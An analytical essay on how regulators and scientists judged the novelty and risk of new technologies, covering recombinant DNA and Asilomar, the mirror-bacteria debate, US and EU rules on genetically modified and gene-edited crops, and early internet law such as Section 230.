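Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired biology at the California Institute of Technology, thought the NIH guidelines missed the larger danger. In October 1976 he wrote that scientists were creating living organisms "unprecedented in the evolutionary order". Because these organisms would reproduce and evolve on their own, he argued, any harm would be "uniquely irreversible". He admitted that he did not know whether there was a hazard, but said nobody could rule one out. Time's 1977 cover story *DOOMSDAY* describes his fear of breaching an "evolutionary barrier" between different kinds of creature. It also quotes the retired biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who asked whether a few scientists had the right to counteract "the evolutionary wisdom of millions of years".

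Bernard Davis, a microbiologist at Harvard Medical School, answered that DNA had probably crossed the barrier many times in nature. Gut bacteria are constantly exposed to DNA from dead human cells, and over millions of years some must have taken it up. If such hybrids had any great advantage, they would already be common. Davis, who publicly offered to drink recombinant DNA, also argued that a microbe needs many adaptations at once to cause disease, so adding one or two genes was unlikely to produce an epidemic.

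Davis's argument took an outside view, but it had one large gap because nobody knew how often natural hybrids arose. Laboratories could also select a particular combination and grow it in quantities that would never occur by chance. His argument was therefore stronger against the fear that any mixing of species was dangerous than against a specific worry, such as a toxin gene in a gut bacterium.

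In 1977 Chang and Cohen tried to show that cells could join pieces of DNA themselves. They used *E. coli* that made the EcoRI enzyme and gave the cells plasmid and animal DNA containing the sites that EcoRI cuts. The enzyme cut the DNA inside the bacteria, and the cells' own machinery joined some of the pieces in new combinations. Chang and Cohen concluded that scientists who recombined DNA in a test tube were only selecting instances of a natural process.

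The experiment showed that a living cell could carry out the essential steps, but not whether or how often bacteria outside a laboratory take up animal DNA and join it to their own. Chang and Cohen had purified the DNA, supplied it in quantity and treated the bacteria to make them absorb it. Critics made these points at the time.

The result influenced Congress more than it deserved to on its own. A federal committee under Donald Fredrickson, the director of the NIH, had recommended a law covering the production and use of recombinant DNA everywhere, and members of Congress had introduced several bills. Cohen circulated his findings before publication. In September 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy withdrew support from his bill, citing new evidence. Cohen discusses his lobbying and his part in Kennedy's decision in *Science, Biotechnology, and Recombinant DNA* (2009). Congress passed none of the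 bills.

Later discoveries favoured Davis. In 1977 researchers showed that a soil bacterium, *Agrobacterium*, naturally inserts its DNA into plant cells, and biologists have since found many cases of genes moving between distant species. Also in 1977, other scientists discovered that most animal genes are split into sections that bacteria cannot put together correctly. This was a barrier between species, but it affected whether an animal gene would work in a bacterium rather than whether it could get there. It made random cloning of animal DNA safer than the Asilomar participants had feared.

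Neither side's view of the barrier could settle the question of danger, because whether a combination of genes occurs in nature does not determine whether it is harmless or deadly. To find out, scientists had to study particular bacteria and genes.

### Testing whether the bacteria could cause disease

In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether anyone could accidentally turn *E. coli* K-12, the strain nearly all the laboratories used, into a dangerous germ. The strain came from a patient in the 1920s and had changed over decades in the laboratory. When volunteers swallowed large numbers of K-12, the bacteria usually disappeared from their guts within days. Researchers had also tried and failed to make the strain harmful on purpose by giving it genes from disease-causing bacteria. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported unanimous agreement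 that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen.

Some of this evidence was available before the rules existed. Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, had told the Asilomar conference that K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria. But according to Fredrickson, the pace of the debate left participants little time to absorb this. The Falmouth conclusion was narrower than some supporters of the research suggested, since it covered only K-12 and only the risk of epidemics. A few participants wrote afterwards that they had not ruled out the transfer of new genes from K-12 to hardier bacteria.

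Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH led a more direct test. They wanted to recreate the situation people had originally feared, a tumour virus inside a gut bacterium, in a form that would reveal any infection. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and triggers antibodies that are simple to detect. Their team put the virus's complete DNA into K-12, then gave mice the live bacteria by feeding or injection. The NIH's rules required the highest level of containment for this work, which delayed it. The team published its main results in 1979.

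Mice that received live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected. Purified viral DNA could infect them after an enzyme had cut it free of the plasmid. Some preparations with two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end also caused infection when injected, but far less efficiently than the virus. Supporters of the research concluded that putting a virus's genes into K-12 made them much safer to handle than the virus. Critics replied that the experiment had shown a new way to transmit an infection. Both were right, but the supporters' point mattered more for the rules, because laboratories were already working with the intact viruses under less strict conditions.

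The team tested only one virus in one species, so the results could not show what would happen with a toxin gene or a different bacterium. But they were good evidence about the scenario that had led Pollack to call Berg. They also illustrated a point that Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant at Asilomar, made afterwards, that scientists could not learn how large the risk was without doing some of the experiments they feared.

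### How the rules came down

The NIH first relaxed the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978. The revised version, in force from January 1979, exempted several kinds of experiment and lowered the containment for many others. The government also enlarged the advisory committee to include more members of the public. In January 1980 the NIH moved most experiments with K-12 to the lowest level of physical containment, and over the next two years it exempted most of them from the guidelines.

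In 1981 two scientists on the advisory committee, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making the remaining rules voluntary, but the committee decided against it. The April 1982 version remained compulsory for institutions that received NIH funds, but it replaced the bans with required review. Parts of the Asilomar agreement survived these changes, and the committee was still meeting in 1990 to consider experiments on human patients.

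Several things made it possible to relax the rules. The Asilomar statement had called the rankings provisional from the start. The rules were guidelines, so the NIH could change them without an act of Congress. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist who voted against the statement, had worried that its recommendations would become legislation, and Kennedy's bill shows that his fear was realistic. The record of safe use was also growing. In 1977 the chemist John Abelson pointed out that five years of work had produced no reported infection. That was weak evidence against rare disasters, but it became stronger as more laboratories adopted the technique.

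### Judging the pause

Watson came to regret signing the Berg letter. He thought scientists had restricted valuable research because of dangers for which they had no evidence, and had frightened the public. Time reports that he called the critics "kooks" and "incompetents". His complaint that research had been held back was partly justified. The moratorium lasted only about seven months and covered two kinds of experiment, but the guidelines slowed work for several years. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard had to take its human insulin experiment to Porton Down, the British centre for defence against biological weapons, to find a laboratory secure enough to meet the rules.

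Berg defended what the scientists had done in a 2008 article in *Nature*, writing that researchers had carried out countless experiments without any known harm to public health. He thought that acting early and in public had earned scientists the trust they needed to continue their work, but he doubted that anyone could repeat this once companies dominated a field.

The better case for the pause is that scientists could end a moratorium whenever they chose, whereas a new organism that spread would have been very hard to recall. In 1974 they could not tell whether the danger was real, but a delay of months was reasonable either way. The case for the later rules is weaker. By the middle of 1977 there was good evidence that K-12 could not easily become dangerous, but the NIH took another eighteen months to act on it. The restrictions also slowed the polyoma experiment, which was one of the best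 ways to learn whether they were necessary.

Asilomar's narrow agenda, which left out weapons, commerce and ethics, helped the participants reach agreement in three and a half days. A group called Science for the People argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the field alone, but the conference did not formally discuss the letter. At the end of the meeting, a Soviet delegate said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. His government had by then set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that later used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons.

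Stanford applied for a patent on the Cohen-Boyer method in November 1974, three months before Asilomar, and 461 companies and other organisations eventually took licences. Cohen told politicians that recombination was a natural process, while Stanford, his university, told the patent office that the method was new. The two claims are compatible, because a person can invent a new way to do what nature already does, but they show that the same technique could count as new for one legal purpose and ordinary for another.

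### Mirror bacteria

Since December 2024 many scientists have argued against making mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many molecules in living things have two possible forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Life almost exclusively uses left-handed amino acids, the components of proteins, and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule.

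WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that immune systems recognise bacteria largely by molecules that fit together, and a mirror molecule may not fit. The same mismatch could protect mirror bacteria from most antibiotics and from the viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment like an invasive species. It would still need food, but BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* points out that some bacteria can live on simple nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published this analysis in *Science* and urged that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

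Davis's answer to Sinsheimer does not work for mirror organisms. Evolution proceeds by small steps and, WHO notes, could not reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. If nature has never produced a mirror organism, there is no natural record from which to draw reassurance. This is a much stronger claim of novelty than the one about species barriers.

The benefits of mirror bacteria also look smaller than those of recombinant DNA, which promised new medicines and a better understanding of genes. Mirror bacteria might produce mirror molecules, which can make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists may be able to make enough of these molecules without any living organism. Rigouts and Becker (2026) are more hopeful in *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, where they mention long-term information storage and new platforms for bioengineering. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror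 bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave countries a strategic advantage, and reports that several scientists who had tried to create mirror bacteria now oppose creating them.

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that the danger is so great. In AAI (2025), a news report from the American Association of Immunologists, he criticised the analysis for neglecting the immune system's ability to respond and the many drugs that might work. He has since pointed to animal studies in which short chains of mirror amino acids provoked strong immune responses, and to several common antibiotics that do not depend on handedness. Like Davis, he appeals to medicine's experience. But a response to a short chain of amino acids does not show that the body could clear a growing infection, and antibiotics would do little for wild plants and animals.

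Scientists can test some of the claims in this dispute more safely than their predecessors could in 1975. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, is offering grants to study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work, neither of which requires a mirror bacterium. According to the United Nations University, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board considers the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high".

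Mirror life was still hypothetical as of November 2026 (Nield, 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*). WHO expects it to be at least a decade before anyone can make it, and other estimates run to 30 years. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. At a 2025 conference marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, participants signed a milder appeal against creating mirror life unless research shows that it would be safe. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, was disappointed that major scientific bodies did not impose a moratorium at once (*Danger in the mirror*, The Biologist).

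The main disagreement is about where research should stop. Many researchers regard a mirror ribosome, the structure that would assemble mirror proteins, as the crucial step. Fady would rather nobody built one, while others want it for manufacturing drugs. Sebastian Oehm, who works on mirror proteins and supports the warning, argues for a limit well short of a living cell, because even a small breach of a later limit could be disastrous. At a 2026 debate in Geneva, Gérard Escher, an adviser to the science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, preferred a few clear, narrow prohibitions to a sweeping global framework, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Governments are considering a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on the length of mirror DNA that companies may sell.

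## Genetically modified crops: two governments, two answers on novelty

By the early 1980s scientists wanted to take engineered organisms out of the laboratory. The rules that followed Asilomar dealt mainly with containment, which is of little use for a crop that farmers will plant across a continent. In 1983 the NIH allowed plant pathologists at the University of California, Berkeley, to spray potato plants with bacteria from which they had deleted a gene that helps frost to form. Bacteria without the gene already existed in nature. A federal judge stopped the trial in 1984 because the agency had not properly assessed the environmental effects, and the researchers did not spray the plants until 1987. The United States decided in 1986 that existing laws could deal with engineered organisms, while the European Community decided in 1990 that it needed a new law.

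### The framework and the directive

The United States set out its policy in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986). Officials described genetic engineering as "an extension of traditional manipulations" that could make similar or identical products more precisely. They noted that farmers and scientists had introduced new plants and microbes for decades, generally without harm. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would therefore regulate food, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pesticides and the Department of Agriculture plants, much as before. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Guide to U.S. Regulation of Genetically Modified Food and Agricultural Biotechnology Products* traces the policy to an assumption that the process of genetic engineering posed "no unique or special risks".

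Officials also had practical reasons to rely on existing laws, which could protect the public at once, and they did not want to hold back an infant industry. The White House predicted that biotechnology would become a major industrial force (Reagan Library, 1986). Fogleman (1987) objected in *Regulating Science* that Congress had designed the existing laws for finished products, and that they fitted research badly.

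In *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990), the Council of the European Communities began with the concern that living organisms may reproduce, cross borders and have irreversible effects. It also wanted to stop differing national rules from obstructing trade. The directive covered any organism whose genes had been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural ...". Developers had to move from the laboratory to the field in steps, taking each step only if the results of the last one were reassuring.

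The American approach is called product-based regulation because the rules depend on what a product is and does, while the European approach is called process-based because they depend on how it was made. Neither government followed its principle consistently. American officials treated a microbe as new if it combined DNA from different genera, and the Department of Agriculture reviewed engineered plants that contained DNA from a plant pest. The Europeans exempted techniques with "a long safety record", including the use of radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, so precedent mattered in Europe too.

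### One soybean, two reviews

Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybean went through both systems in the 1990s. Glyphosate, the herbicide Monsanto sold as Roundup, kills plants by blocking an enzyme they need to make certain amino acids. Monsanto's scientists gave the soybean a bacterial gene for a version of the enzyme that glyphosate does not block, so farmers could spray a whole field and kill the weeds without killing the crop.

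| | United States | European Community |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered review | Plant-pest DNA in the soybean, its use as food, and the spraying of glyphosate on it | The genetic modification |
| Who decided | The Department of Agriculture, FDA and EPA, each on its own question | One national authority, then the other member states and, if they disagreed, the Commission |
| Main question | Would it act as a plant pest, and did the bean differ from other soybeans as food? | Was its release safe for health and the environment? |
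| Result | Free to plant from 1994 | Free to import and process from April 1996, but not to plant |

In the United States, the soybean came under the Department of Agriculture's rules largely because Monsanto had used a stretch of DNA from a plant virus to switch the new gene on. Monsanto petitioned the department in September 1993 and received a decision in May 1994. In Europe, it applied through Britain. A national authority had 90 days to assess a product, and the other member states then had 60 days to object, so an application could succeed in five months if nobody objected or asked for more information. Some governments did object, so the European Commission had to decide.

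Both governments ended up examining many of the same facts about Monsanto's soybean, but neither examined a similar one from DuPont. In the early 1990s DuPont introduced soybeans that tolerated a different group of herbicides, the sulfonylureas. Its breeders had used a chemical to cause mutations and kept the plants that survived spraying. These soybeans served much the same purpose as Monsanto's, but they did not need the department's review in the United States and would have been exempt in Europe. A purely product-based system would have required a review of both companies' soybeans or of neither.

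### New to the patent office, familiar to the regulator

Companies that asked regulators to treat their crops as familiar were also patenting them as inventions. The United States Supreme Court had made this possible in 1980, when it decided *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* by five votes to four. Ananda Chakrabarty, a microbiologist at General Electric, had put several plasmids into one bacterium so that it could break down several components of crude oil. The patent office refused to patent the bacterium because it was a living thing. The majority held that he could patent it because it had "markedly different characteristics from any found in nature". In 1948 the court had rejected a patent on a mixture of natural bacteria that helped plants obtain nitrogen, because the bacteria in it acted just as they did in nature.

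Chakrabarty made his bacterium without recombinant DNA. He moved natural plasmids between bacteria by conjugation, a kind of bacterial mating, and fused two of them with ultraviolet light. European ministers later listed conjugation among the techniques that do not count as genetic modification. So his bacterium, though new enough for an American patent, would probably have fallen outside the European law on modified organisms.

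Regulators used a different test, substantial equivalence, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development set out in 1993. A company compares its modified crop with a familiar counterpart, then focuses safety testing on the differences. Monsanto measured the protein, oil, fibre and natural toxins in its soybeans, found them similar to those in ordinary soybeans, and tested the added protein separately.

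A genetically modified crop can be new enough to patent and still be substantially equivalent to a conventional crop. A patent requires at least one new and useful difference made by a person. Substantial equivalence requires that the differences not make the food more dangerous. One added gene can meet the patent requirement while having almost no effect on the food's safety.

The two claims conflict when a company uses equivalence to avoid examining the difference it has patented. Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer complained in *Nature* in 1999 that Monsanto had tested the composition of soybeans that had not been sprayed with glyphosate, although farmers would buy them in order to spray them. Monsanto's later tests on sprayed soybeans found much the same composition, which was reassuring, but the critics were right that the company should have tested sprayed soybeans first.

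Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, bought cheap soybeans from a grain elevator that mixed Roundup Ready beans with others. He planted them, sprayed the field with herbicide, and saved seed from the plants that survived. In 2013 the Supreme Court held unanimously that he had infringed Monsanto's patent by growing new copies of its invention. The elevator had no duty to keep the beans separate, because regulators saw no relevant difference between the two kinds.

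### Which predictions came true

The best review of the evidence is *Genetically Engineered Crops*, which the US National Academies published in 2016. Its committee examined about 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that foods from the modified crops then on sale were riskier to eat than other foods. It also compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten these foods since the mid-1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where they mostly had not. It found no pattern in cancer, obesity, diabetes or food allergies suggesting harm from the crops. A small effect could easily go unnoticed in such trends, but they are much better evidence against a large effect, which many opponents had predicted.

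The officials of 1986 were therefore broadly right about food. Supporters of the crops were less accurate about the benefits. The committee found that insect-resistant crops had reduced losses to pests, but saw no sign that genetic engineering had changed how fast American yields were rising. In 1986 the White House listed crops that "make their own fertilizer" among current projects, but farmers still do not have them.

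The European concern about irreversible releases was justified in at least one case. In 2003 glyphosate-tolerant creeping bentgrass, a grass for golf courses, escaped from trial fields in Oregon, and the companies responsible have never removed all of it. It has been a nuisance in irrigation ditches, but not a disaster. The committee found no conclusive evidence that modified crops had caused environmental problems, but it called resistant weeds a major problem for farmers.

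Herbicide-resistant weeds were the most predictable failure. If farmers use the same herbicide year after year, the few weeds that survive produce most of the next generation. In 1970 a researcher reported that groundsel in a Washington State nursery had become resistant to the herbicide simazine, and by 1990 resistance had appeared in dozens of weed species. Roundup Ready crops encouraged farmers to rely on one herbicide over a far larger area than before.

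Monsanto's scientists argued in 1997 that weeds were unlikely to become resistant to glyphosate. They noted that farmers had used it for more than twenty years with almost no resistance, and they doubted that nature would repeat the complex engineering needed to make a tolerant crop. Their argument rested partly on precedent, but they used glyphosate's own record rather than that of herbicides in general. That record came mostly from years when farmers could not spray glyphosate on a growing crop without killing it. Resistant ryegrass had already appeared in Australia in 1996, on land where nobody had grown a modified crop. Resistant horseweed appeared in Delaware's Roundup Ready soybeans in 2000, and more than 50 weed species worldwide are now resistant.

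American regulators did better with insects. Companies had given maize and cotton a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt, for a protein that kills certain caterpillars. Organic farmers had sprayed Bt for decades, and by 1990 one moth species had become resistant to it in the field. The EPA therefore required growers to plant a refuge, an area of the same crop without the gene. If one in 1,000 copies of the relevant insect gene is a resistant version, and an insect needs two resistant copies to survive, only one insect in a million will survive. That survivor will probably mate with one of the many susceptible insects from the refuge, and their offspring, with one resistant copy each, will die on the Bt crop. The committee concluded that refuges had delayed resistance where the crop made enough of the toxin and farmers followed the rules.

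The EPA could require refuges because it treated the toxin in the plant as a pesticide. With Roundup Ready crops, the Department of Agriculture asked mainly whether the plant was a pest, and the EPA approved the herbicide without a comparable plan for resistance. The EPA did not require such a plan for a herbicide used on a modified crop until 2014. The weed problem came entirely from the crop's traits, and a product-based system should be good at catching problems of that kind. American officials were right that the method of breeding posed no special risk, but they neglected an ordinary risk that came with the product.

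### Delay, gaps and trust

The European system was slow. The Community approved no new modified crop between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 five governments announced that they would block new approvals until it had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) replaced the 1990 law but kept the same trigger for regulation. BASF, a German chemical company, first applied in 1996 to grow a potato that made starch for industry, received approval in 2010, and stopped selling the potato in Europe two years later. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, put the cost of developing an approved crop at several tens of millions of euros. They argue that this keeps everyone but large multinationals out of the market, a result most critics of those companies did not want.

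One clear advantage of a process-based law is that a developer cannot easily avoid it. In 2011 the Department of Agriculture decided that it had no authority over a glyphosate-tolerant lawn bluegrass because the developer, the lawn-care company Scotts, had used a gene gun and no DNA from plant pests. The bentgrass that had escaped in Oregon was also glyphosate-tolerant, but it was subject to review because it contained plant-pest DNA.

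Defenders of the European law also say that people will accept a new food only if they trust the authorities who approve it. The Commission approved Monsanto's soybean two weeks after the British government admitted that eating beef from cattle with "mad cow disease" had probably killed people. Ministers had spent years assuring the public that the beef was safe. The Commission did not require a label on the soybeans, and the first shipments arrived that autumn mixed with ordinary soybeans. Europeans had good reasons to distrust official assurances, and those reasons had little to do with genetics.

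Strict rules probably did not restore Europeans' trust. European governments continued to disagree about crops that their own scientific advisers considered safe, and since 2015 they have been able to ban cultivation without giving evidence of a risk. A special approval process may also have led shoppers to think the food was dangerous, much as the 1974 moratorium had made recombinant DNA look alarming. But the American approach did not persuade the public either. In 2014 the Pew Research Center found that 37 percent of American adults thought modified foods were generally safe, compared with 88 percent of scientists in the country's largest scientific society. Two years later Congress required companies to disclose modified ingredients, though the FDA had for decades seen no reason for a label.

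### Gene editing

Gene editing made both triggers harder to apply. CRISPR, which researchers developed into an editing tool in 2012, can change or delete a few bases at a chosen place without leaving foreign DNA in the plant. Regnault-Roger and colleagues report that 92 percent of recorded edits in crops are small changes of this kind, which laboratories usually cannot distinguish from natural mutations. Inspectors cannot enforce a rule about how a plant was made when tests cannot show which method the breeder used.

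In July 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the law on genetically modified organisms covered plants made with newer methods of causing mutations, such as gene editing. Plants made with the older methods, radiation and chemicals, remained exempt. Many plant scientists thought this absurd, because radiation causes mutations at random, while gene editing targets one gene. That precision was a reason to expect gene editing to be safe, but lawmakers had based the exemption on a record of safe use, and gene editing had hardly any record in 2018.

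The European Union has since changed the law. Negotiators agreed on a text in December 2025. Agence Europe's *EU Council of Ministers expected to ratify text on new genomic techniques* reported that six governments, including Austria and Hungary, had said they would vote against it and that three, including Germany, planned to abstain. Parliament approved the text without amendment on 17 June 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Adoption of Legislative Acts Following the European Parliament's Second Reading* (2026). The European Commission says the new rules will apply from 17 July 2028 and that edited plants remain under the old rules until then.

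The new law divides plants into two categories if their genes come only from species they could cross with. Plants in category 1 could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding, and regulators will treat them almost like any other plant once a national authority has checked them. Their seed bags will still carry a label, and organic farmers may not use these plants. Category 2 covers plants with more complicated changes. These stay under the old rules, as do all plants with genes from species they could not cross with. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* describes this as a shift towards regulating what plants "finally look like genetically and not how they were made".

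The test for category 1 limits the size and number of the changes, so it still measures how novel a plant is rather than how dangerous. Changing a single base can make a plant tolerate a herbicide, while many changes together may do nothing important. Claire Robinson of the campaign group GMWatch and the geneticist Michael Antoniou also reject the test, though for the opposite reason to most plant breeders. They argue in *Submission of Claire Robinson, Co-Director, GMWatch and Michael Antoniou* (2026) that the criteria are not enough by themselves to show that a plant could occur naturally.

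Lawmakers made an exception for herbicide tolerance, which always puts an edited plant in category 2. The Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026) explains that such crops can produce resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique". This is the lesson of the Roundup Ready crops, but the law applies it to only some herbicide-tolerant plants. European farmers already grow herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape and sunflowers developed through conventional breeding and older mutation methods, and these do not need the same authorisation.

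The tension over patents has also returned. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), a developer who wants category 1 status must show that a plant is equivalent to a conventional one and, in the same procedure, declare any patents that cover it. Both statements can be true, for the same reason as before. But small breeders have more cause to worry than they had with Roundup Ready soybeans, because a patented edit may look exactly like a mutation that arises in their own fields. Lawmakers responded with a voluntary code of conduct and a study of the effects. IP Helpdesk (2026) reports that some members of Parliament still wanted a clear legal rule on patenting genetic traits.

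In the United States, the Department of Agriculture had tried something similar in May 2020, when it exempted plants with certain changes that conventional breeding could also produce. Farming and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the whole rule. Hess reports in *New court ruling overturns USDA rule on genetic engineering in plants* that Judge James Donato found "significant errors" in those exemptions and in the department's decision not to use its powers over noxious weeds. Officials had said for more than ten years that they needed those powers, then dropped the idea without addressing their own earlier concerns. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that under the 2020 rule, an engineered plant could count as a noxious weed only if its ordinary counterpart was one. Officials therefore could not have used those powers against a normally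 harmless plant that a new trait had made invasive.

The judge decided that the department had not justified its rule, not that edited plants are dangerous. The department returned to its earlier rules, which emphasize plant-pest DNA, and restarted the old procedures between January and March 2025, according to APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*. Decisions it had made under the 2020 rule remain valid.

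Developers are using the old procedures again. In August 2026 the department deregulated an American chestnut tree engineered to tolerate the blight that nearly wiped out the species (Bergeson, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*, 2026). The scientists who developed the tree, at a state university in New York, had first petitioned in 2020. In November the department announced a new petition for an engineered maize (Bergeson, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*, 2026). Many edited crops will face fewer requirements, because a plant that contains no DNA from a pest may not need the department's approval.

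## The internet and the case for special rules

American officials regulated engineered crops under existing statutes, and American judges tried a similar approach with the first commercial online services, which let subscribers read and post messages over a telephone line. Two New York judges compared the services to different things and reached opposite results, and in 1996 Congress adopted a special rule for online services.

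### Bookstore or publisher

The first case concerned Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalists. An outside firm wrote it and loaded it onto CompuServe, a large online service. Cubby, which was developing a rival product, sued CompuServe for defamation over statements in the newsletter. Under American law, a publisher who repeats a libel is generally as liable as the person who wrote it, but a bookseller is liable only if he knew or had reason to know about it. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), Judge Peter Leisure compared CompuServe to a bookstore, a library and a newsstand. He ruled in its favour because it had no chance to review Rumorville before subscribers read it, and nobody had shown that it knew of the statements.

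Prodigy, a competitor, advertised itself as a service for families. It screened messages for obscene words, published guidelines and let "board leaders" delete posts. In October 1994 an anonymous user wrote on its "Money Talk" board that Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage, had committed fraud in a share offering. The firm sued for $200 million. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain held that Prodigy had made itself a publisher by choosing to edit. (The firm's president later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, so the user may have been right.)

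The two decisions gave online services a reason not to moderate. A service that read nothing was protected like a bookseller, while one that removed some bad messages could be liable for every one it missed. Prodigy's users posted about 60,000 messages a day. At one minute each, reading a day's messages would have taken 125 people working eight-hour shifts. In comparing Prodigy to a newspaper, Ain assumed that anyone who edits some of the material can check all of it, which was no longer true of Prodigy. Here the claim that the technology was new was about scale, and it had a solid basis.

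Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 largely to reverse the Prodigy decision. The law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posted. A second provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Section 230 does not shield services from federal criminal law or intellectual property claims, among other exceptions.

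Courts soon read Section 230 more broadly than the bookstore comparison required. In 1995 someone on America Online posted fake advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with them. At one point he received an abusive call about every two minutes. Zeran complained repeatedly, but new posts kept appearing. A bookseller who ignored such warnings could be liable, but in 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected America Online even after it had been warned. The judges reasoned that services would otherwise delete anything that anyone complained about.

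The result combined parts of several older rules.

| Business | Liability for other people's words | Free to refuse them? |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Full, even for a reader's letter | Yes |
| Bookstore | Only if it knew or had reason to know | Yes |
| Telephone company | Almost none | No, it must serve all paying customers |
| Online service under Section 230 | Almost none in most civil cases, even after notice | Yes |

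No earlier medium had both the telephone company's protection and the newspaper's freedom to choose.

### A new medium, or a new place

Section 230 was part of the Communications Decency Act, which also made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, answered the act on 8 February 1996 with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. He told governments that their ideas of property, expression and identity did not apply online because those ideas depended on matter, and "there is no matter here". Goldman (2010), in *Kozinski and Goldfoot on Cyberspace Exceptionalism and Internet Regulation*, points out that Barlow told governments both that they should not regulate the internet and that they could not. The second claim is a prediction that later events have tested.

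The law professors David Johnson and David Post gave a more careful version that year in *Law and Borders*. They argued that borders make sense in law because most of an act's effects fall near where it happens, because the people there have some say over their government, and because crossing a border warns travellers that the rules may change. A web page appears everywhere at once, and its readers notice no border. Every country could therefore claim to regulate every page, and none would have a better claim than another. They proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place where operators and users would develop their own law. Even so, they found a precedent in the law merchant, the rules medieval traders developed among themselves because local lords' law did not suit trade between regions.

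The most influential statement came in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), which struck down the ban on indecent material. Justice John Paul Stevens called the internet "a unique and wholly new medium of worldwide human communication", repeating a finding of the trial court. The ACLU, which brought the case, had gone slightly further in its brief, describing the internet as having "no parallel in the history of human communication".

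Stevens's reasoning relied much more on comparisons than that phrase suggests. The government cited a 1978 case in which the court had let regulators act against a radio station for broadcasting a comedian's "Filthy Words" in the afternoon. Stevens rejected radio as a model for three reasons: Congress had always regulated broadcasting, early frequencies were scarce, and programmes could take listeners by surprise. He preferred a 1989 case about recorded sexual messages on the telephone, in which the court had struck down a total ban partly because callers had to choose to dial. The trial court had found that internet users, too, "seldom encounter content 'by accident'". Stevens also compared a person in a chat room to a town crier and a person with a web page to a pamphleteer. He used the law's own novelty as an argument against it, calling the breadth of the act "wholly unprecedented".

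Five days later the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, the product of work led by Ira Magaziner, a presidential adviser. It asked governments to recognise the internet's unique qualities and not to assume that rules for telephones, radio and television would suit it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Magaziner promoted a "market-driven model" in which governments would mainly provide a predictable legal setting for contracts. They would give up most attempts to tax or censor the internet or to apply telecommunications and competition law to it. He made an exception for intellectual property, which he thought needed "strong protection". Like the biotechnology companies that wanted patents but no special review, the policy's supporters wanted to keep some old rules.

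### Three replies

Judge Easterbrook's "law of the horse" was a warning to legislators as well as to law schools. He thought legislators made mistakes most often when a technology was changing fast, and advised them to keep rules clear, create property rights where none existed and make it easier for people to bargain. Magaziner's programme was similar, although he thought the internet's unique qualities called for a light touch, while Easterbrook thought it needed no law of its own. Their disagreement about novelty therefore made little difference to the policy they favoured.

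Jack Goldsmith answered Johnson and Post in *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998). He argued that people had long committed fraud and libel across borders by post and telephone, and that courts had rules for deciding whose law applied. A country could not punish every foreign website, but it could act against people, companies and property on its own territory, including the local firms that carried the traffic. Most users therefore had little to fear from the laws of distant countries where they had no assets. Enforcement did not have to be perfect, because fewer people would break the law if doing so became more expensive or inconvenient.

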